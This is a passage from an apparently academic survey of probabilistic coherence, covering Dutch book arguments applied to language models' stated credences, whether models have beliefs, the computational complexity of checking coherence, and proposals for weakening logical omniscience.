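A person who was unsure about the three hypotheses would bet using the weighted average of the probabilities they give, rather than as if the most likely hypothesis were certain. For A this is 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and the averages for B and for "A or B" are 25% and 46%. Since 21 and 25 add up to 46, these credences are coherent, as a weighted average of coherent credences always is. In Goldstein's example, though, the model assigns zero probability to the answer "21%".

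A different model might work out the averages internally and then put almost all of its probability on "21%". Goldstein accepts that this is conceivable but thinks training discourages it. People write many different probabilities, so the best prediction of their text spreads probability over many answers. Developers also often add a penalty for extreme predictions.

This reply is about how developers train models, which they can change. For example, they can score a model's stated forecasts by squared error once the outcomes are known. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so this training favors the average. It also favors giving the same answer every time, because random variation around 21% adds to the error. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on forecasting outcomes and found that it became less incoherent, although they had not targeted coherence.

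A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers could also get the averages by listing the hypotheses and doing the arithmetic. An operator could instead leave the model unchanged, sample many answers to each question and report the mean, which would approach 21%, 25% and 46%.

Goldstein's example proves that answers can be incoherent even when the probabilities behind them are coherent, but not that this must happen. Goldstein notes that the example works only if the most likely hypothesis has less than half of the weight. If hypothesis 1 had a weight of 0.6, greedy selection would produce 30%, 40% and 70%, which are coherent.

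The argument also assumes that the model's probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, so that its answers about "A or B" fit its answers about A and about B. Without that assumption, a model could settle on "no" for both A and B, and then give "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B". This would make its answers consistent but its predictions worse, because people who accept A generally accept "A or B" too. Goldstein suggests that researchers could test how much predictive accuracy a model would have to lose to become coherent in this way.

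### Authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a theorem about a different source of incoherence, which is in the probabilities themselves and so doesn't depend on how the model picks an answer. In its setup, two authors have written equal amounts of the training text, and each is perfectly consistent. One asserts a claim φ and the other denies it, and they tend to write in different styles, say formal and casual. Let ρ be a number between 0 and 1 measuring how closely style goes with author, so that the one who asserts φ writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the one who denies it writes casually with the same probability.

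The best possible predictor of this text uses the style of a question to estimate which author's answer should follow. Its credences in φ are

$$q(\varphi \mid \text{formal}) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad q(\varphi \mid \text{casual}) = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

If ρ is 0.6, the author who asserts φ wrote 80 percent of the formal text and 20 percent of the casual text. The predictor has a credence of 0.8 in φ when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. A bettor can buy a ticket on φ for 0.2 in the casual style, sell it for 0.8 in the formal style and keep 0.6 whether or not φ is true. With half a ticket on each side, the arbitrage profit is 0.3 per unit of total stake, or ρ/2 in general. More data or a larger model would not remove this profit, because 0.8 and 0.2 are the correct predictions of the text.

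Within either style, the predictor is coherent. A formal question about φ gets 0.8, and a formal question about not-φ gets 0.2. Hofweber and colleagues claim that inconsistent training text could leave a model with credences above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation. Disagreement between consistent writers can't produce that by itself, because averaging their views gives coherent credences. Some writers would have to contradict themselves, or the wording of the two questions would have to affect the prediction as a difference in style does. The second possibility is realistic, since people who write "Was the moon landing real?" and people who write "Was the moon landing faked?" may well belong to different groups.

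One objection is that the predictor has done nothing wrong, since style is evidence about the author and a good reasoner takes evidence into account. Dragonevskiy agrees, but argues that using the model for advice is different because users choose the language and format of their questions, and these choices are not evidence about φ. Asking in French whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, gives no information about prime numbers. Dragonevskiy therefore describes the defect as a mismatch between simulating text and advising people, not as a mistake in probabilistic reasoning.

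The reply works for a fixed claim, but somebody has to decide which rewordings leave the claim unchanged. Dragonevskiy leaves that decision to whoever deploys the model, and it is not always easy. Someone who asks whether cycling on the "pavement" is legal probably means under British law, while someone who asks about the "sidewalk" probably means under American law. These are different questions, so a good adviser might answer them differently.

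The theorem also covers only models that predict text as well as possible, and most models have had further training. Dragonevskiy argues that developers can close the gap only by training a model on comparisons between contexts. That seems too strong when the truth of φ is known, because rewarding accurate credences in both styles would push them toward the same value. Developers can't give that reward for open questions, so training on comparisons may be the only remedy there.

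### Whose credences have to fit together

The Dutch books of Goldstein and Dragonevskiy combine answers from separate sessions, so they count as a failure of rationality only if one reasoner is responsible for all the answers. One candidate is the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same across conversations. But the same weights can produce the opinions of an astronomer or a flat-earther, depending on what the user asks for. If the weights are a single believer, that believer is very incoherent, even though the model is doing what its users want. Goldstein mentions an alternative from Shanahan and colleagues, who see a model as a role-playing device that takes on a different character in each context.

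On that view, the believer might exist only for a single session. Goldstein agrees that the model can be coherent within a session, since it can see its earlier answers and add them up.

However, the answers in a coherent session can depend heavily on which question comes first. Suppose the model treats its earlier answers as settled. If the user starts with A, the answer "30%" fits only hypothesis 1, so the model then gives 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". If the user starts with "A or B", the most likely answer is "30%", which rules out hypothesis 1, and the model then gives 10% to one of the two propositions and 20% to the other. Both sessions are coherent, but a bettor who buys "A or B" at 30% in the second session and sells it at 70% in the first still makes $40.

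Goldstein compares this to a person whose inclinations to bet are incoherent but who sticks to the bets they remember making. It is unclear whether such a person has coherent beliefs or just a policy of not contradicting themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a session, but they leave open what that stability should consist of.

Andrews proposes testing coherence within a fixed role, which is broader than a single session but narrower than everything the weights can produce. The test excludes the flat-earther, because asking for that character changes the role, but it covers a weather forecaster who answers in many separate sessions. Andrews also counts different responses to two descriptions of the same problem as a violation, so the gap between formal and casual questions is a fault as long as the role stays the same. Fixing the role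 does not settle everything, because a model in the role of a forecaster could still be unsure which of Goldstein's three hypotheses is true.

The last candidate is the product that people use, which includes the weights, the operator's instructions and the method of choosing answers. An operator who averages many samples has a more coherent product than one who takes the most likely answer, even if the weights are identical. Goldstein and Levinstein also separate the model from the chatbot built on it. They think questions about representing the world are mainly about the model, while questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot.

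Coherence can matter in a product that has no beliefs. If two thermometers in the same spot differ by five degrees, at least one of them is wrong. Hofweber and colleagues recognize a thin sense of "rational" in which a system is rational if it does its job, and in this sense the coherence norm depends on what the product is for. A forecasting service should give the same probability for the same claim in every session. A tool for writing fiction doesn't need to, since its users may want characters who disagree. For a model that gives advice, it seems most sensible to apply the norm to a fixed role within the product, because that is what users think they are consulting.

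### How much coherence a believer needs

Some philosophers think that a thing has to be fairly coherent to have beliefs. Donald Davidson argued that we can make sense of someone's beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system. One reason, which Wilder gives in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, is that any behavior fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs explains nothing without a standard for what a rational agent would believe. Wilder adds that no agent, human or otherwise, fully meets such standards.

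Herrmann and Levinstein turn this idea into a set of tests for a model's internal states. Researchers look for these states by training probes to tell whether the model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
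- **Coherence:** it roughly follows the rules of logic and probability, and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

Coherence in this sense also requires the representation to cover combinations of sentences. A probe that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the sentence that joins them with "and".

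The standards matter because accuracy alone can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that other researchers had trained on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when negated sentences were added, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence is not enough either, since a representation of what is true in some fictional world could be just as coherent as one of what is actually true.

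Models can meet all four standards to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models, since people don't have it either, and they set no minimum. Mendozza and Søgaard tested models against the four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026). Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their internal activity along the directions found by the probes reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate. Matta, Naphade and Zou likewise report in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common readouts can systematically violate the conditions for coherent beliefs even when they appear well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.

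Someone who argues that models have beliefs could say that a model's internal states are more coherent than its answers. There is some evidence that the two differ. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a forecasting model and got substantially better calibrated forecasts than the ones it stated. But better calibration does not establish that the internal states are coherent.

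Goldstein argues that internal states of this kind would not be beliefs even if they were coherent, because a person's beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, while a model's probabilities directly produce its output. Goldstein allows that a network could in principle develop something like beliefs and desires in its inner layers, but argues that its choices would still be too incoherent to express them. This second argument depends on the claim that a text predictor's answers must be incoherent, and a model that states averages is a counterexample.

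Goldstein also compares models with people, whose choices are often incoherent too. Psychologists can explain many human lapses as noise, or as biases that interfere with an underlying tendency to choose sensibly. On Goldstein's account, a model's lapses need no such explanation, because its outputs just follow its token probabilities. But someone who wants to predict those probabilities in a new case may still need to know what the model represents as true. In the later paper with Levinstein, Goldstein is more open to the view that models have minds. The two find strong evidence that models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act.

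If believers have to be fairly coherent, then a severely incoherent model is arational instead of irrational. For example, a model with a credence of 0.9 in almost every claim and also in its negation would hardly have beliefs at all. Coherence as a norm of belief would then apply only to models that are already fairly coherent. Nobody in this debate has said exactly how coherent a model must be to have beliefs. Goldstein suggests that it might be enough for a model to behave coherently as often as people do, and proposes that researchers build a benchmark to measure how often models behave incoherently.

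## What complexity theory says about achieving coherence

How much coherence we can fairly expect from a reasoner depends partly on how much computation coherence takes. For a short list of propositions it takes very little, because one can list the possible worlds and look for weights that reproduce the credences. For long lists, no known method is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

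### Probabilistic satisfiability

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution could produce a given set of credences in logical formulas. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) uses an example from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, with credences of 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "if A then B". No probability distribution could produce these credences. In logic, "if A then B" means "not-A or B", and since not-A has a credence of 0.2 and B has 0.3, "not-A or B" can have at most 0.5.

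In general there are n basic propositions, like A and B, and m formulas built from them. The credences are coherent if the equations in the definition of coherence have a solution, with one unknown weight for each world. Finding those weights is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly relative to their size, but this one can be enormous because each new basic proposition doubles the number of worlds. With 300 basic propositions there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

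Complexity theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Probabilistic satisfiability is in NP, even though a distribution over 2ⁿ worlds can take a very long time to write down. The weights have to satisfy only m + 1 linear equations, one for each of the m formulas and one to make the weights add up to 1. By a standard theorem about linear programs, if any solution exists, there is one with at most m + 1 weights above zero. Someone with coherent credences in 50 formulas about 300 basic propositions could therefore prove that they are coherent by listing at most 51 worlds and their weights.

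Finding those worlds is the hard part. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. One way to prove the second claim is to consider the case where every formula has a credence of 1. These credences are coherent exactly when some world makes all the formulas true. Deciding whether such a world exists is satisfiability, or SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem.

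The problem stays NP-complete even if each formula involves at most two basic propositions, joined by "or", although ordinary satisfiability is easy for such formulas. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a map can be colored with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match. For each country, the claims "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue" each get credence 1/3. Every claim that a country does not have two given colors at once gets credence 1, as does every claim that two neighbors do not share a given color. Since the three color credences add up to 1 and the colors exclude each other, every world with positive weight gives each country exactly one color. Neighbors also differ in every such world, so it is a correct coloring. Conversely, rotating the colors of a correct coloring gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three produces exactly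 these credences. So the credences are coherent if and only if the map has a correct coloring.

A Dutch book against incoherent credences is also short to write down, since it consists of one stake per formula. But checking that the bettor wins in every world requires finding the world in which the bettor does worst. This is a version of maximum satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of choosing which basic propositions are true so that the formulas made true have the greatest total weight. Georgakopoulos and colleagues use this connection to build an algorithm. In betting terms, it proposes stakes, looks for a world in which they fail to make a profit, adjusts them and tries again. It needs only a modest number of rounds, so it is fast whenever maximum satisfiability is easy, for example when the formulas link basic propositions in pairs and the links form no loops.

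### Inference in Bayesian networks

A reasoner could avoid this checking by deriving every credence from one distribution. A Bayesian network stores such a distribution compactly. It gives each variable a probability that depends only on the few variables that directly influence it, and together these probabilities determine the probability of every world. Credences correctly derived from the network are always coherent, but deriving them can be as hard as checking for coherence.

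A network can have a fair coin for each of n basic propositions and further variables that compute whether some formula F is true. If F is true in s of the 2ⁿ worlds, its probability is s/2ⁿ, so computing that probability exactly amounts to counting the worlds where F is true. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) classifies inference in a closely related kind of program as one of the hardest problems in a class called PP. PP covers questions about whether most of a huge number of cases have some property, and it contains all of NP.

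An approximate answer is easy to get in this example. Toss all the coins 10,000 times, count how often F comes out true, and the error will typically be about half a percentage point. The trouble starts when the reasoner has to take account of unlikely evidence. Add one more fair coin, X, and suppose the reasoner learns E: either X landed heads and F is true, or X landed tails and every basic proposition is true. Then

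$$P(X \text{ heads} \mid E) = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

This probability is 0 if no world makes F true and at least 1/2 if any world does, so a method that always came within 0.2 of the right answer could solve satisfiability. Estimating the probability by tossing coins no longer helps, because E may turn up only once in 2ⁿ⁺¹ attempts. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard in general.

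### Coherence within small groups

If checking full coherence takes too much computation, a reasoner can check local coherence instead, which requires only that credences be coherent within every group of at most k related propositions, for some small k. A list of 1,000 propositions has about 166 million groups of three, but each group has at most eight combinations of true and false, so a computer can check them all. The computation needed rises steeply with k, since the same list has about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

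Dragonevskiy connects this standard with betting by considering bettors who can combine at most k related propositions in a single set of bets. (The traders in logical induction are instead limited in computing time, and can go on trading forever.) Dragonevskiy proves that the most such a bettor can be sure of winning, per unit of total stake, equals the largest violation of coherence in any one group. A reasoner is therefore safe from all these bettors exactly when the reasoner is locally coherent. The payoff of a bet on three propositions, for example, depends only on which of those three are true, so the ordinary betting theorem applies to each group separately.

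Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the geometry behind this is older. Itamar Pitowsky studied the solid shape that coherent credences form, and Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams showed in 1990 how to approximate such shapes by a series of increasingly strict local conditions. Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan's 2008 work on statistical models uses the simplest of these approximations. Dragonevskiy's contribution is to match each level of strictness with a class of bettors.

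To see what small groups can miss, suppose that three countries, A, B and C, will each either sign a treaty or not. Someone has credence 0.9 in each of the following claims:

- A and B differ.
- B and C differ.
- A and C differ.

Any two of these credences are coherent together. The first two, for example, fit a distribution that gives probability 0.8 to both claims being true, 0.1 to only the first being true, and 0.1 to only the second being true. But if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C have made the same choice, so this distribution gives "A and C differ" a probability of only 0.2.

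At most two of the three claims can be true, because three countries with two options can't all choose differently. A bettor sells the reasoner one third of a ticket on each claim and collects 3 × 0.30 = 0.90. If all three countries choose the same option, no ticket pays and the bettor keeps the full 0.90. Otherwise exactly two claims are true, so the bettor pays out 0.667 and keeps 0.233. No set of bets with the same total stake can guarantee more. Credences of 2/3 in each claim are coherent, so no bettor can guarantee a profit at those prices. The reasoner's prices differ from them by 0.233 per ticket, which can add at most 0.233 to the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

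Checking groups of three exposes the problem here, but in larger examples, even checking larger groups can miss it. Suppose 101 yes-or-no facts are arranged in a ring, and a reasoner is certain that each differs from the next. Yes and no can't alternate all the way around a ring with an odd number of facts, so at least one of the 101 claims is false. But any 100 of them can be true together, so a bettor who can combine only 100 claims has no sure profit. A bettor without that limit can sell the reasoner 1/101 of a ticket on every claim, collect 1 in total, pay out at most 100/101, and keep at least 1/101, or about 0.01.

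The hidden profit in the ring is small, but in other networks it can be large. Graph theorists have proved that some networks have no short loops, yet however their points are divided into two sets, nearly half of the links join points in the same set. Let each point be a yes-or-no fact, and suppose that a reasoner is certain that every two linked facts differ. Any small group of these claims is coherent, because its links form no loop and the facts can alternate along them. But a bettor who sells the reasoner equal amounts of all the claims is sure to keep nearly 0.5 per unit of total stake, since nearly half of the claims must be false. Local coherence therefore puts little limit on how much a reasoner could lose to a bettor who can consider all the claims together.

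Small checks are enough when the links between propositions form no loops. Suppose the reasoner has a credence in every basic proposition, and every other formula links two of them. If the credences in each linked pair and the formulas about it are coherent, the whole set is coherent. One can build a distribution for the whole set by starting from any basic proposition and working outward, drawing each neighbor's truth value from the distribution for that pair, given the value already drawn. Family trees and simple chains of cause and effect have this structure, but a set of claims that all bear on one another does not.

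### Pseudodistributions

Besides checking groups, another way to limit the tests that credences have to pass is to consider all the facts together but use only simple algebra. Let the variable a be +1 if country A signs and −1 if it doesn't, with b and c defined the same way for countries B and C. The product ab is +1 if A and B choose the same and −1 if they differ. A credence of 0.9 that they differ gives ab an expected value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

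A square is never negative, so under a real probability distribution its expected value can't be negative either. Since a², b² and c² are all 1,

$$(a+b+c)^2 = 3 + 2(ab+bc+ca).$$

With −0.8 for each of the three products, the expected value is 3 − 4.8 = −1.8, so no distribution could have produced the credences.

A pseudodistribution of degree d assigns an expected value to every product of up to d facts, and it must pass every test of this kind in which the square has degree at most d. These expected values need not come from any real probability distribution. Boaz Barak and David Steurer suggested in 2014 that pseudodistributions could represent the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computation. For a fixed degree, a computer can search for a pseudodistribution in polynomial time, to any desired precision. Raising the degree makes the standard stricter.

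The treaty example shows the difference between degrees. If each of the three credences is 0.75 instead of 0.9, each product has an expected value of −0.5. The square above then has an expected value of exactly 0, and the credences pass all the other tests of degree 2 as well. They fail at degree 4, where one of the tests is

$$(1+ab+bc+ca)^2 = 4 + 4(ab+bc+ca).$$

Its expected value is 4 − 6 = −2. The three credences pass this test only if they add up to at most 2, which is exactly the condition for full coherence.

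| Credence in each claim | Groups of two | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | pass | fail | fail | 0.233 |
| 0.75 | pass | pass | fail | 0.083 |
| 0.66 | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

Algebraic tests can also detect incoherence that is spread over many propositions. In the ring of 101 facts, certainty that two neighbors differ gives (a + b)² an expected value of 0, so a pseudodistribution has to treat b as −a. The next fact must then equal a, and after 101 steps a must equal −a, which is impossible. Degree-2 tests are therefore enough to rule out the ring, although checking groups of 100 claims is not.

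Both standards become stricter as a reasoner gets more computing power, which makes them more promising for limited reasoners than full coherence. But neither gives a reason to choose a particular k or d.

### What the hardness results do not show

A reasoner can be fully coherent with almost no computation if its credences do not have to meet any other requirements. Checking whether a given set of credences is coherent is hard, and so is finding coherent credences that also meet other requirements. NP-completeness therefore does not imply Dragonevskiy's conclusion that any limited agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level of the hierarchy of groups.

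For example, a reasoner could toss a coin for each of 300 basic propositions to decide whether it is true, and record the resulting world. The reasoner then gives any formula credence 1 if it is true in that world and 0 if it is false. Checking a formula is quick, and the credences are fully coherent, with every tautology of propositional logic getting credence 1. To get less extreme credences, the reasoner could draw 100 worlds and report the share in which the formula is true.

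These credences are useless, of course, because they ignore everything the reasoner knows. Someone who is certain of some premises has to use worlds in which all of them are true, and finding even one such world is satisfiability again. The computational cost comes from being coherent and respecting one's evidence at the same time. (In arithmetic even the cheap trick fails, because no program can work out the truth value of every sentence in even one world that is consistent with the axioms.)

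Hardness results also concern the worst case. If P and NP are different, every method for checking coherence is slow on some inputs, but it may be fast on most of the inputs that people care about. Random satisfiability problems with three basic propositions per clause are typically easy when they have few or very many clauses, and hardest at around 4.2 clauses per basic proposition. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow similarly says that even if P and NP are different, existing SAT solvers and neural networks may work well on the problems that matter in practice.

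Many questions people ask language models have a simple structure. Andrews and Sarkar asked 14 questions about a stock's next-day return. The ranges in those questions divide the possible returns into only a few pieces, each corresponding to one world, so there are far fewer than 2¹⁴ worlds to consider. A tiny linear program can check the answers for coherence.

Complexity theory offers even less of an excuse for a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, since checking them takes one addition. A model asked about A and not-A in separate sessions can't see its other answer, but more computing power wouldn't fix that, and the model could still avoid the inconsistency if it always calculated its credence in not-A by working out its credence in A and subtracting from 1. The same applies to giving a conjunction a higher credence than one of its parts, or giving a range of outcomes a credence that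 differs from the sum of the credences in its pieces. NP-completeness is relevant only when a reasoner has to make many credences consistent and their logical connections form loops.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow a method has to be. Even if P and NP are different, the time needed to solve an NP-complete problem could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. To claim that a problem needs exponential time, researchers usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that there is a constant c above 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of basic propositions. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each clause joins three basic propositions or their negations with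 "or". It is also a special case of probabilistic satisfiability in which every credence is 1, so if the hypothesis is true, checking coherence needs exponential time in the worst case too.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with n basic propositions and m clauses in time

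$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n the time falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the other algorithm without human input. Both algorithms also count the worlds that satisfy a formula, and both refutations have computer-checked proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since published a self-contained 18-page proof.

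The Exponential Time Hypothesis can no longer be used to argue that checking coherence needs exponential time, but its refutation doesn't automatically give us a faster way to check. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the traveling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of probabilistic satisfiability. The obvious translation has to describe up to m + 1 worlds with n truth values each, so 100 basic propositions and 100 formulas become more than 10,000 variables. Much smaller increases can also cancel the benefit. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes problems for which a natural translation multiplies the number of variables only by about log n, which is still too much for the new bounds to help.

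Maximum satisfiability, to which Georgakopoulos and colleagues reduced the problem, offers a more promising route. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) shows that Anthropic's method can count the worlds in which exactly j clauses are true, for every j, and that it takes less than exponential time when there are not too many clauses. However, that version gives every clause the same weight, and the reduction needs clauses with different weights.

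The new algorithms have no practical use at present. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would not fall to n/2 until there were 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number with 78 digits. The actual figures are far worse. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, even after improvements, would overtake the best existing methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main bound tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

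A weaker hypothesis could replace the old one for many purposes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^0.99) on inputs of length L, or in time 2^(L^c) for any other fixed c below 1. The October algorithms are consistent with this conjecture because their exponent, though smaller than n, exceeds n^0.99 when n is large enough. If the conjecture is true, checking coherence still takes very close to exponential time in the worst case, since satisfiability is a special case of it.

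Whether a polynomial-time method exists depends on P versus NP, which is still open. Fortnow strongly believes that P and NP are different but does not expect to live to see a proof.

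## Coherence limited to what a reasoner has considered

Local coherence still covers propositions the reasoner has never considered. Another way to weaken the standard is to apply it only to propositions the reasoner has considered.

De Finetti already partly limited coherence to what a person has considered. He let people price whichever events they liked and tested only those prices, without assuming that they had a credence in every proposition that could be built from a basic list. Someone who has priced rain at 0.7 and wind at 0.6 is coherent without having a credence that both will happen. If a bettor later asks for a price on both, it has to be between 0.3 and 0.6 to stay coherent. De Finetti proved that coherent prices always leave at least one coherent price for any new event, so a person can add prices as questions come up.

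Limiting coherence to the propositions a reasoner has considered removes the need to have opinions about everything, but it doesn't remove the requirement of logical omniscience. Someone whose only opinion is a probability of 0.5 for an unfamiliar tautology is still incoherent, because the tautology is true in every possible world. A proof can reveal that some probabilities were incoherent all along, but it never changes which ones are coherent. A norm that excuses the logic student therefore has to change the list of worlds as well as the list of propositions.

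### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

In 1967, Hacking replaced the logically possible worlds in the Dutch book argument with the worlds that are possible as far as the person knows. Peirce's law is true in every logically possible world, but a student who hasn't worked through the truth table doesn't know that. For the student, worlds in which the law is false are still possible. A bet against the law would win in those worlds, so a credence of 0.5 in the law no longer leads to a Dutch book.

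Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, extends the idea to the accuracy theorem. He also defines the worlds without mentioning knowledge. A world stays possible for a person until observation, testimony, reasoning or some other mental activity rules it out. The central step in both theorems does not require the worlds to be logically consistent, so it still works when inconsistent worlds are included. The resulting norm, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the worlds they have not ruled out.

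Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". Someone who hasn't noticed this has eight worlds to consider, one for each way of assigning true or false to the three sentences. Any credences are a weighted average of these eight, so the norm even permits a lower credence in C than in A. Noticing what C means rules out four worlds. The credence in C must then be at least as high as the credence in A or in B, and no higher than their sum. If the person also learns that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain and the credence in C must equal the sum.

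Under Pettigrew's rule, a person who makes such a discovery assigns weights to the old worlds that match their old credences, deletes the worlds that the discovery rules out, and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose someone knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4, 2/3 and 3/4 in A, B and C. If they learn that A and B aren't both true, their credences become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7.

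Sometimes only one set of weights fits those old credences, but often many do. Suppose someone hasn't yet noticed what C means and has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.4 in C. One set of weights that fits gives 0.1 to each of the four worlds that will remain possible once the person notices. The new credences are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Another set gives 0.4 to the world where all three sentences are true and 0.5 to the world where all three are false, which leads to a credence of about 0.44 in each sentence. Pettigrew's rule allows both results. It forbids the person to keep a lower credence in C than in A, but it doesn't determine which credence should change, or by how much.

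### Unproved entailments as propositions

A problem about scientific evidence led to another version of Hacking's idea. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory seems to rule out arguments like this. In Bayesian theory, evidence supports a hypothesis if learning the evidence would raise one's credence in the hypothesis, and nobody can learn what they are already certain of.

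The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), answers that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that the hypothesis h entails the evidence e. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as anyone proposed h. Garber thinks it absurd that the usual theory treats such ignorance as irrational. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

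Garber compares probability theory to a hand-held calculator for particular problems. The user enters only the sentences the problem involves, and the calculator ignores their internal structure. One of these sentences can be "h entails e". A world is any assignment of true or false to the sentences entered, so "h entails e" is true in some worlds and false in others, and a credence of 0.4 in it is coherent.

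Garber adds one rule, that e must be true whenever h and "h entails e" are both true. For example, a reasoner with a credence of 0.9 in h and 0.9 in "h entails e" must have a credence of at least 0.8 in e.

In Garber's numerical example, a scientist is certain of e and has a credence of 0.4 in h and 0.4 in "h entails e", distributed like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
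| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The scientist treats a proof that h entails e exactly like an observation. When the scientist finds the proof, only the first column remains, and the credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber also considered a simpler rule, which is to become certain of "if h then e" and then somehow restore coherence. But a scientist who is certain of e is already certain of "if h then e", so under this rule the proof would change nothing.

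Garber proves that credences like those in the table are possible, but doesn't prove that a scientist ought to have them. If the numbers in the first column were 0.1 and 0.3, and both numbers in the second were 0.3, the totals would be the same but the proof would lower the credence in h to 0.25. The credence rises to 0.75 because the scientist already thought h more likely if it entailed e. Garber expects the historical cases to be like this, but leaves that to further study. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that approaches of this kind have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. Even if Howson is right about Mercury, someone could still use Garber's method to represent uncertainty about an entailment.

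Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology built from the sentences entered, and with 300 sentences, finding them all is as hard as satisfiability. Whether a credence is coherent can also depend on how the user enters a sentence. A student with a credence of 0.5 in Peirce's law is incoherent if the calculator contains p and q and builds the law from them, but coherent if the user enters the law as a single unstructured sentence. Garber admits that the added rule does not guarantee that "h entails e" expresses an entailment, since "It is Tuesday and e is true" would satisfy the rule too.

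### Limits on sentences and on steps

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed assigning probabilities to a limited set of sentences, where a logical relation counts only if the reasoner can establish it using sentences in the set. Suppose some axioms entail a lemma by a simple step, and the lemma entails a theorem by another. If the set contains the axioms and the theorem but not the lemma, a reasoner may be certain of the axioms and have a credence of 0.5 in the theorem. Adding the lemma completes the proof within the set, so the credence in the theorem must then be 1. A reasoner may therefore have to change a credence just because they thought of a new sentence.

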